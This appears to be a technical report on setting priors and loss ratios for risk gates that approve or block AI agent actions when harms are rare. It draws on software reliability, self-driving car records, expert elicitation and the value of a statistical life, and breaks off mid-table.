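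The researchers could fit the losses because the simulator records what each failure does. They acknowledge that without such a signal or an explicit policy, someone has to set the losses by hand, and that a sensitivity analysis can describe how the gate depends on those numbers but cannot remove the dependence.

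## Why data seldom corrects the prior when harm is rare

Once a gate has recorded enough outcomes, including a reasonable number of harms, the data will outweigh the designer's hand-set prior, and two designers who started far apart will end up with nearly the same estimate. This is why hand-set priors are usually defended as temporary. But if harm is so rare that none has happened yet, the designers' estimates may never converge, and more data can even push them further apart.

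### Three priors and a clean record

After n uses without harm, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a posterior mean of a / (a + b + n). As n grows, a and b become negligible in the denominator and the estimate approaches a / n. The ratio between two analysts' estimates therefore approaches the ratio of their a values.

| Prior | Mean before any data | After 1,000 clean uses | If the next use does harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
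| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.001% | 0.10% |

The analysts with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) start with the same estimate and end up a factor of two apart. Those with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) start a factor of 50 apart and end up a factor of 100 apart, and another million clean uses would not narrow the gap. A single harm would cut it from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2, because it adds 1 to each analyst's a. After ten harms, the gap would be about 10%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the number of harms and hardly at all on the number of uses.

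Beta(0.01, 0.99) has a mean of 1% and a weight of one observation, but before any data is collected, it gives an 87% probability that the harm rate is below one in a million. Beta(0.5, 0.5) also has a weight of one observation, but it puts that probability at 0.06%. The prior weight is therefore a poor guide to how a prior will behave when the record shows no harm, and the first parameter, a, is a better one.

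The choice of a also determines how soon a gate starts approving. With a loss ratio of L, the threshold is 1 / (1 + L), and the posterior mean drops below it when

n > a × L − b

At a loss ratio of 10,000, the gate needs 100 harm-free uses under Beta(0.01, 0.99), 5,000 under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 10,000 under Beta(1, 1). Those uses have to come from tests or supervised trials, because no outcome is observed when the gate blocks an action.

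### The rule of three

It is possible to ask what a clean record shows without using a prior at all. If the true harm rate is p and the uses are independent, the probability of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, so that any higher rate would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 / n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean uses, the upper bound is 0.3%.

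Supporting a harm rate below one in a million takes about 3 million uses without harm at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%. If one harm occurs, the requirement at 95% rises to about 4.7 million uses. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would need 600 days without a harmful action to reach 3 million. A release gate makes far too few decisions to approach these numbers.

A gate still needs a prior under the rule of three, because it needs a probability and the rule gives only an upper bound, 3 / n. Using that bound as the probability leads to about the same decisions as setting a to 3 in the prior, which may be a sensible level of caution but is still the designer's choice.

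### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for systems in civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

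They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and they describe beliefs about the rate with a Gamma distribution, the counterpart of the Beta distribution for failures per hour. Here a is roughly a count of earlier failures and b a count of earlier hours. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini use a flat prior, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of another t hours without failure becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand. An observer would need to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

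The result depends on a, as it did for the three analysts. With an a of 0.1 instead of 1, the same thousand hours would give even odds of about another million. But most of that confidence would come from the prior, as Littlewood and Strigini show with a similar example. They look for a prior that gives even odds of a million clean hours after a clean test of only a thousand. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test, it already gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

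There is also no obvious neutral prior to fall back on. Shrinking a and b towards zero seems to leave everything to the data, and it works well if the record contains some failures. If there are no failures, which is when a safety assessor most needs the method, the posterior is no longer a valid probability distribution and can't be used to make predictions.

Other kinds of evidence also have limits. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessor started with a uniform prior over its success rate, the probability that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the eleventh project resembles the other ten. Running several independently written versions of a program also helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Multiplying the miss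 rates of two classifiers in a gate is the same mistake, since it assumes that they fail independently.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

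If the data can't correct the prior, an assessor can at least build fewer assumptions into it. This is the idea behind conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2011 for safety-critical software. The assessor gives only a partial prior, one or two statements that the available evidence supports. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many complete priors satisfy such a statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the weakest support that any of them gives to the claim being assessed, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

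Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent's harm rate is at most 0.1%, does not specify how the other 10% is distributed, and then observes 1,000 clean uses. The prior that gives the highest posterior mean puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate the statement allows, and the other 10% at about 0.2%. The clean record would nearly rule out a much higher rate, and a lower one would barely raise the average.

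Each rate's weight is its prior probability times the chance that it produces a clean record. The weight is 0.9 × 0.999^1000 = 0.331 for the 0.1% rate and 0.1 × 0.998^1000 = 0.0135 for the 0.2% rate. The posterior probability of the higher rate is 0.0135 / 0.3445, or about 4%, and the posterior mean is 0.104%.

More testing barely lowers the worst-case mean, which is approximately 0.1% plus 0.039 / n after n clean uses and so never drops below 0.1%. The assessor's partial prior allows for a rate of exactly 0.1% and contains no lower rate that a long clean record could favour instead. Testing does increase confidence in weaker claims. For example, worst-case confidence that the rate is below 0.2% starts at 90%, reaches 96% after 1,000 clean uses and exceeds 99.9% after 5,000.

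The result is very different if the assessor can justify 90% confidence that the rate is exactly zero, for instance with a proof or an exhaustive check. The worst-case mean is then about 0.039 / n, which is 0.0039% after 1,000 clean uses and keeps falling. Strigini and Povyakalo studied this use of evidence that software is fault-free in 2013. This approach suits a small program with a precise specification much better than a language model, for which hardly anyone could defend 90% confidence in perfect behaviour.

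The worst-case prior is used to bound the answer, even though a distribution concentrated on two exact rates is unlikely to match anyone's opinion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors "degenerate". As the assessor adds more statements, the bound approaches the ordinary Bayesian result for a complete prior. The method still needs hand-set numbers unless a proper elicitation supplies them, but a designer who can defend 90% confidence in a rate below 0.1% no longer has to invent the rest of the distribution.

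### Self-driving cars, where the data did arrive

Developers of self-driving cars do collect data on this scale, but it can still be too little to show that fatalities are rare enough. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to American roads, where people died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

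In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles at 50,000 paid rides a week. But by the end of June 2026, Waymo had already driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 51 million of them in the preceding three months. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million about a week later.

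For injuries, this evidence is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers have in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

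There is still little evidence about deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In one of them, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died. Most of the 78 crashes seem to have been other drivers' fault, and this one may have been too. But the human fatality rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo's miles cannot be treated as free of fatalities. With one death, the required mileage rises from 275 million to about 435 million. In its data release for March 2026, Waymo said it did not report fatal crashes separately because it had not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

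After more than a quarter of a billion miles, the analysts with a = 1 and a = 0.01 would agree about some of these risks but not others. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, so their estimates of the injury rate would be within 1% of each other. There were roughly three crashes with a serious injury or death, so their estimates of that rate would differ by about a third. If there has been only one death, their estimates of the fatality rate would still differ by a factor of two.

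A gate for rare harms gets most of the data that could correct its prior only after it has approved something. The same is true of self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove safety before release, and Waymo drove most of these miles after it had opened its service to the public. Waymo describes the crash statistics as a retrospective check and bases its release decisions on a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

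### When the trials are not identical

All the calculations so far assume repeated trials with the same harm rate. Even Waymo's record only approximates this. Waymo pools miles from different versions of its software and hardware because splitting them would weaken the statistics. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless operation in four more cities and had begun testing on a new type of car. Conditions can also change by accident. Understanding AI describes a case in which a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around it.

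AI models change more often and less predictably than cars do. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has changed a model's behaviour so much that its old record is uninformative, and would give such a model a prior of 1%. The estimate for the updated model is then at least 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, even if the old version had a billion clean uses. Only clean uses of the new version can lower that figure. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time again.

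A change of users can have the same effect without any change to the model. Suppose a team tests an agent on 10,000 tasks, of which 100 involve a production database. One database task in a thousand does harm, and all other tasks are safe. The test has a 90% chance of finding no harm, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of harm. For a customer who uses the agent on production databases half the time, the true rate is 0.05%. The team's calculation is correct, but the bound applies only to the mix of tasks it tested.

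Even with the same model and users, a thousand actions in one long session are not a thousand independent trials. They may all go well for the same reason, such as the agent having understood the task correctly at the start. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests where one result may depend on the previous one, and finds the worst-case priors.

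Adversaries are harder to handle because they do not pick inputs at random. If one input in a million makes an agent do harm, 100,000 random tests have only a 10% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, which brings the harm rate for that attacker's requests close to 100%. Harmless use by ordinary users cannot bound this rate, however much of it there is, so a gate needs separate evidence from people who are trying to make the agent do harm.

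Designers can limit how far a clean record lowers a gate's estimated probability of harm. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, however good its record. An AI gate could use the same floor for its probability of harm. With a loss ratio of 10,000 or more, it would then never approve an action on its own, and the designer would have to add an independent safeguard or make the harm less severe, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot delete.

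## How priors are obtained from records and experts

The prior for a rare harm has to be defensible from the start if outcomes are unlikely to correct it. A designer can calculate the prior from past cases, adopt a conventional distribution meant to assume as little as possible, or ask people who know the system.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases that turned out harmful. To calculate one, the designer first has to decide which past cases count, and this set of cases is called the reference class. Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage snapshot in production, and the company's log (with invented numbers) looks like this:

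| Reference class | Past actions | Harmful | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All actions by the agent | 100,000 | 12 | 0.012% |
| Deletions | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Deletions in production | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Deletions of production snapshots | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The request belongs to all four classes. With a loss ratio of 100 and no other evidence, the threshold is 0.99%, so the gate blocks the request if the designer picks the third class and approves it otherwise. Narrower classes resemble the request more closely but contain fewer cases, and the designer can't determine from the log how to weigh resemblance against the number of cases. Bernardo (2001) notes in *Bayesian Statistics* that a probability only sometimes corresponds to the frequency of "similar" events in "similar" conditions.

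A common compromise is to base the prior for the narrow class on the wide one. The other 1,960 deletions include four harmful ones, a rate of 0.2%. Giving that rate a prior weight of 40 produces a Beta(0.08, 39.92) prior, and updating it on two harms in 40 production deletions gives 2.6%. With a weight of 400, the result is 0.64%, and the gate approves the deletion. Statisticians can estimate the weight from how much harm rates vary between classes, but only if several classes have enough recorded harms to compare.

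Base rates are the least controversial source of priors when the population is stable. James Berger, a leading critic of priors based on opinion, accepts base-rate priors in his *Rejoinder* (2006) where science has established the distribution, as with a genetic trait in a known population. Such well-established base rates are rarely available for an AI agent whose model changes every few months.

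### Opinion, convention or consequences

Without a usable record, many analysts use a default prior. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) observes that people often choose priors for practical or computational reasons, rather than because of strong beliefs or overwhelming prior information. For an unknown rate, the usual defaults are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The Jeffreys prior is also the "reference prior" for a rate, the prior under which statisticians expect to learn the most from the data.

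These defaults can give noticeably different results. Bernardo gives the example of 100 people screened for an infection, none of whom has it. He calculates an 84% probability that fewer than 1% of the population are infected, whereas the uniform prior would give 64%.

In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, Berger (2006) argues that statisticians should use formally derived default priors with confidence and treat casual ones with caution. One of his reasons is that most of the scientists in a drug trial come from the company that wants to sell the drug, so regulators prefer an analysis that leaves out their opinions. The same reasoning applies to an AI risk gate whose vendor supplies the prior.

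Berger also gives evidence that default priors can work. A psychiatrist asked him how to express the uncertainty about whether a patient with a positive test has the disease. The answer depends on three rates: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often it gives a false alarm. A gate that interprets a classifier's flag needs the same three rates. Berger gave each rate a Jeffreys prior, updated it on the available data, drew 10,000 sets of rates, and calculated the patient's probability for each set. He then cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the results to get an interval. In simulations with samples of 20, these intervals missed the true value on each side 2.2% to 2.9% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. A standard method missed 0.03% to 4.4% of the time. But no rate in these simulations was below 10%, so they give little evidence about how well the method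 handles harms that happen once in 10,000 actions.

Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that informed opinion is the only feasible starting point for many practical problems. He compares a woman who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first with a man who claims to foresee coin flips. Each is right in nine of ten trials. If someone with a real ability is equally likely to have any success rate, this result is about nine times as probable with the ability as with guessing. A prior probability of 50% that the woman has the ability should then rise to about 90%, while a prior of one in a million for the man should rise to only about one in 100,000. A default prior that treats both claims alike leaves out what most people would consider the main difference between them, which is how plausible they were before the trials.

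Expert opinion can also reduce the number of tests needed. Goldstein and his colleagues turned software testers' beliefs about likely faults into a probability model for the telecoms company BT. The model selected eight tests that were together more efficient than 233 tests the original team had designed.

In a heated exchange between objective and subjective Bayesians, O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", language he admitted was deliberately dramatic. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from any particular set of data. That is reassuring for ordinary statistics, where the data usually influence the conclusions more than the priors do. But for rare harms the data have very little influence, so the two camps' priors can lead to opposite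 decisions.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, judge a prior by the data it predicts, regardless of its origin. In their example, a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, there is a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more daughters. But the proportion of girls at birth is so stable across populations that a difference of even one point is hardly credible. With a prior that puts most differences at around a tenth of a point, the best estimate falls from 8 points to 0.007. The seemingly neutral uniform prior made huge differences plausible, and the data were too weak to correct it.

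A designer can easily run the same check on a gate's prior. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both have a mean of 1%, so both predict an average of ten harms in the first 1,000 actions. But the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is 9% under the first prior and 93% under the second. The second prior's average of ten therefore comes entirely from the other 7% of cases, which average about 140 harms each. A designer who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the prior before any data arrive.

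A gate should probably use Berger's defaults for a classifier's error rates, which developers can test on thousands of examples, and informed judgement for the harm rate. Gelman and colleagues' check is worth running on both.

### One elicitation, from question to prior

Suppose a company wants a prior for an agent's changes to production databases, and its best source is an engineer who has run those databases for years. The company first defines an event that two people would count in the same way, such as "data loss, or an outage of more than an hour, within seven days of the change". "Harm" would be too vague. The company then asks the engineer how many of every 1,000 changes will have this result over the long run.

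Small ambiguities in a question can badly distort experts' estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of simulated experts about ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. After the researchers restated the question, one panel's estimates were within 6% of the median human answer.

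The engineer then practises on questions with known answers to learn how often the truth lies outside the ranges she gives. Berger illustrates why this training matters with a study of vehicle fuel economy that had about 3,000 parameters. He and his colleagues elicited priors from statistically sophisticated engineers, whose initial ranges were so narrow that different engineers' distributions virtually never overlapped.

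The interviewer then asks for percentiles, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values so that the engineer does not fix on a best guess and adjust too little from it. The engineer gives a median of 5 per 1,000, meaning she thinks the true rate is as likely to be above this as below it. Her 95th percentile is 20 per 1,000, so she sees a one-in-twenty chance that the rate is higher.

Two percentiles determine a Beta distribution. When rates are small, the ratio between the percentiles depends almost entirely on the first parameter, a, and a ratio of 4 means a is about 1.1. The second parameter, b, then sets the scale, and a median of 0.5% means b is about 158. The result is Beta(1.1, 158), with a mean of 0.69% and a prior weight of 159.

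The engineer never mentioned 159 observations, so the interviewer shows her what her answers imply. They imply an 11% chance that the next 1,000 changes all go well, and that 159 clean changes in a row should halve her estimate. If she would barely change her mind after 159 clean changes, or would change it completely after 20, the Beta distribution does not describe her beliefs and they need to try again.

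Suppose that on reflection she keeps the median at 5 but raises the 95th percentile to 40, because she remembers a migration that went badly wrong. The fitted prior becomes roughly Beta(0.515, 48), with a weight of 49 and a mean of 1.06%. At a loss ratio of 100 and with no other evidence, the gate now blocks a change it would have approved under her earlier prior. Her median is the same, but expected loss depends on the mean, which the longer upper tail raises. Experts who give ranges that are too narrow therefore tend to make a gate both too lenient and too slow to update on new evidence.

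The last step is to write down her reasons, including the migration. Without them, a later reviewer can't tell whether a new backup system should change the estimate.

### Group protocols

A designer who consults several experts also has to decide how they interact and how to combine their answers. In the Delphi method, developed at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s, experts answer separately and give written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers in further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

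In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) mentions that Oakley and O'Hagan supply software and an online course for SHELF.

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi process. Experts estimate alone, discuss the results as a group, and then revise their estimates privately, so they need not agree. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in their range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much language models help attackers.

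These procedures make it harder for one loud participant to dominate, and they leave a record. But a group can follow any of them faithfully and still be wrong, and the procedure itself would not reveal the error.

### Weighting experts by known answers

In Roger Cooke's "classical model", the analyst tests experts by adding calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, to the questions of interest. For a gate, these could be questions about failure counts from past quarters that the experts haven't seen. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. If the percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th.

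The statistical accuracy score measures how compatible the expert's results are with these shares. Let n be the number of questions, s the observed share in each range, and p the expected share. The analyst calculates

2n × sum of s × ln(s / p)

and finds the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, the score behaves like this:

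| True values in the four ranges | Outside the expert's 90% range | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

A second score, informativeness, rewards narrow distributions, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy varies much more than informativeness, so narrow ranges rarely give an inaccurate expert a high weight.

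*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 expert panels that used the method, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) covers 33 further applications between 2006 and March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The experts were answering questions in their own fields, in professionally contracted studies.

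The benefit of the weights is more contested. Critics such as Robert Clemen have argued that performance weighting does not reliably beat a simple average. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that it outperformed equal weighting in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weighting, so they also set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still had the better combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. Its advantage came from narrower distributions, and its statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower than that of equal weights.

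For a gate on rare harms, an accurate upper tail matters more than a narrow distribution, so weighting the experts equally may be safer. Calibration questions are worth asking whichever weighting is used, because the answers show whether the panel's ranges can be trusted.

### Priors from language models

Expert time is expensive, so researchers have started to ask language models for priors instead. To get priors for simple medical prediction models, Capstick and colleagues rephrased a task description in 100 ways, asked a language model each time for the mean and standard deviation of every coefficient, and combined the answers into one distribution. On private data about urinary tract infections in 78 people with dementia, the resulting predictor needed only about 15 labelled examples to match the best accuracy obtained with an uninformative prior, and reached it 220 days earlier in the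 study's timeline. The researchers had not published the data, so the language model could not have memorised the answers.

Beating an uninformative prior is a weak test, though. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions, and compared them with estimates from small random samples. Overall, a model's prior was about as good as an estimate from five observations. o4-mini's prior beat a sample of five on 74% of health questions but only 37% of labour market questions. Against a sample of 30, the figures were 38% and 9%.

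This suggests a weight of around five for such a prior, far below the engineer's 159. But a low weight isn't cautious when harm is rare. With a mean of 0.5%, a prior with this weight would give an estimated harm rate of 0.0025% after 1,000 clean actions, compared with about 0.09% for the engineer's prior.

Models also understate their uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, requesting a range with a 95% chance of containing each answer. The ranges contained the true answer between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. On the American health data, the models' estimates also tended to be too low, with a median of 18% where the true median was 40%. Priors with a similar bias would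 lead a gate to underestimate how often common failures occur.

The researchers corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to determine how much to widen a range. They set aside 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of its stated range, and found the multiple of that width that covered about 95% of the errors. Extending the remaining estimates by the same multiple of their stated widths brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Like Cooke's method, this one requires known answers to similar questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a user can check the newer models in the same way.

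Panels of simulated experts do better on central estimates than on uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz had the same model play all five experts on a panel. They gave the experts the published success rates of other AI agents on three security benchmarks and asked them to predict the missing rate. For the two strongest models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

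Agreement within a panel of simulated experts is also weak evidence. In a ransomware study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts varied less than human ones, although their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel, so anyone using this method should at least compare several models.

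### What a documented prior records

Goldstein wants every probability in an analysis to be a well-sourced statement of belief by an individual. For the database prior, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Event and period | Data loss, or an outage of more than an hour, within seven days |
| Cases covered | Production database changes by the current model with its current permissions |
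| Source | The engineer's name and experience, the data she saw, and any stake she has in the launch |
| Answers | Every percentile, before and after feedback, with her reasons |
| Test | Her ranges on questions with known answers, and how many contained the truth |
| Conversion | The fitting method, Beta(1.1, 158), and the prior weight of 159 |
| Expiry | A new model version or wider permissions |

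If the prior comes from a log, the record needs the reference class, the alternative classes the designer rejected, and the counts in each. If the prior is a default, the record needs the default's name and the data it predicts. For a panel, the record also needs the rule for combining the members' answers.

Goldstein describes what can happen when someone quotes a probability without the assumptions it depends on. A British mother was wrongly imprisoned for murdering her two baby sons after the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified at her trial that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of a single death, about one in 8,500, which is valid only if deaths in the same family are independent. Meadow said he was quoting a thorough study by experts he respected.

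ARF labels its priors "expert-elicited" without naming an expert or a procedure, which gives a reader even less to check. The priors could have come from a careful study, from one engineer's guess, or from adjusting the parameters until the answer "looks nice", which Berger calls perhaps the most questionable practice of all. A vendor can attach the label just as easily in each case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even if real experts supplied the numbers, they may not have been accurate. Most of the experts in Colson and Cooke's studies failed the accuracy test, and only a record of the answers can show whether ARF's experts would have passed.

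## How losses are set, and whose losses they are

Enough recorded harms can show that a prior was wrong, but no record can show that a loss ratio of 100 is wrong, because the ratio expresses how much worse someone thinks one mistake is than another. Part of every loss is factual, such as how many hours a repair takes, and the rest is a value judgement. The formula only works if that judgement is in the same units as every other loss in the table.

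### Costs with a market price

The easiest losses to set are those a company already pays for, such as staff time. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for valuing that time. Analysts without better data double the hourly wage to cover benefits, taxes and overheads. An engineer paid $60 an hour therefore costs $120 an hour, or $2 a minute.

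Suppose a review takes this engineer three minutes ($6) and a needless block wastes half an hour ($60). A harmful database change takes 20 hours to repair ($2,400) and loses $9,600 of profit from missed sales. The loss from approving a harmful change is then $12,000 and the loss ratio is 200, so a gate that can only approve or block should block when the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If the gate can also consult a perfect reviewer, it should approve below 0.05%, block above 90%, and request a review in between.

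All of these losses fall on the company. If the outage also wastes an hour for each of 1,000 customers, their lost time is worth $20,270 at HHS's standard value for unpaid time, $20.27 an hour. Including it raises the loss ratio to 538 and lowers the two-action threshold to 0.19%. But unless a contract or a court makes the company pay for its customers' time, no one will find a reason in its accounts to include that loss.

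### The value of a statistical life

Deaths have no market price, so regulators use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk of death by one in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which left out what a life is worth to family and friends.

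The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) currently uses a figure of $14.2 million. HHS's central figure for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Suppose a hospital's agent edits prescriptions, a harmful edit kills one patient, and a needless block costs $60. At $14.2 million, the gate should block when the probability of a death exceeds about 4 in a million. Across HHS's range, the threshold varies from about 3 to 9 in a million.

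The transportation figure comes from wages. Economists estimate how much more employers pay for riskier jobs, after adjusting for other differences between jobs and workers, and divide the extra pay by the extra risk of death. This assumes that workers know the risks. The department found 15 studies that used a complete count of fatal injuries at work, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It excluded two of the others because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, seemed implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. Today's figure of $14.2 million is the nine-study average adjusted for changes in prices and incomes. Even this unusually well-researched loss depends on a judgement about which studies to believe, although the department published its reasons and anyone can redo the calculation.

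The department also warns that the value doesn't apply to large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 can't pay $1 million to avoid a risk of one in ten. So a gate shouldn't use the value to justify an action that puts one identifiable person in serious danger.

Adopting a standard value for a life also sets a policy on how much different people's lives count. The transportation department uses one value regardless of age or income. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

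### Asking people what they would pay or trade

For a harm such as a privacy breach, a designer may have neither invoices nor wage data and have to ask people. The simplest question is how much they would pay to prevent it, but the answers often barely change with the size of the harm. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The transportation department notes the same weakness in surveys about fatal risks, where the amounts people say they would pay do not reliably grow in proportion to the risk. A gate that took its losses from such a survey might treat a leak of 200,000 customer records as hardly worse than a leak of 2,000.

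The wording of a choice can also affect which losses people accept. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of people chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 patients for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. A designer can at least ask about a gate's losses both ways, as harms prevented and as harms let through, and see whether the answers agree.

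Swing weighting avoids money altogether. A team lists the possible harms with the worst level of each, imagines all of them at their worst, and picks the one it would most like to move, or "swing", to its best level. That swing gets a weight of 100, and the team rates the others relative to it. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Harm | Worst level | Weight of the swing | Loss per unit |
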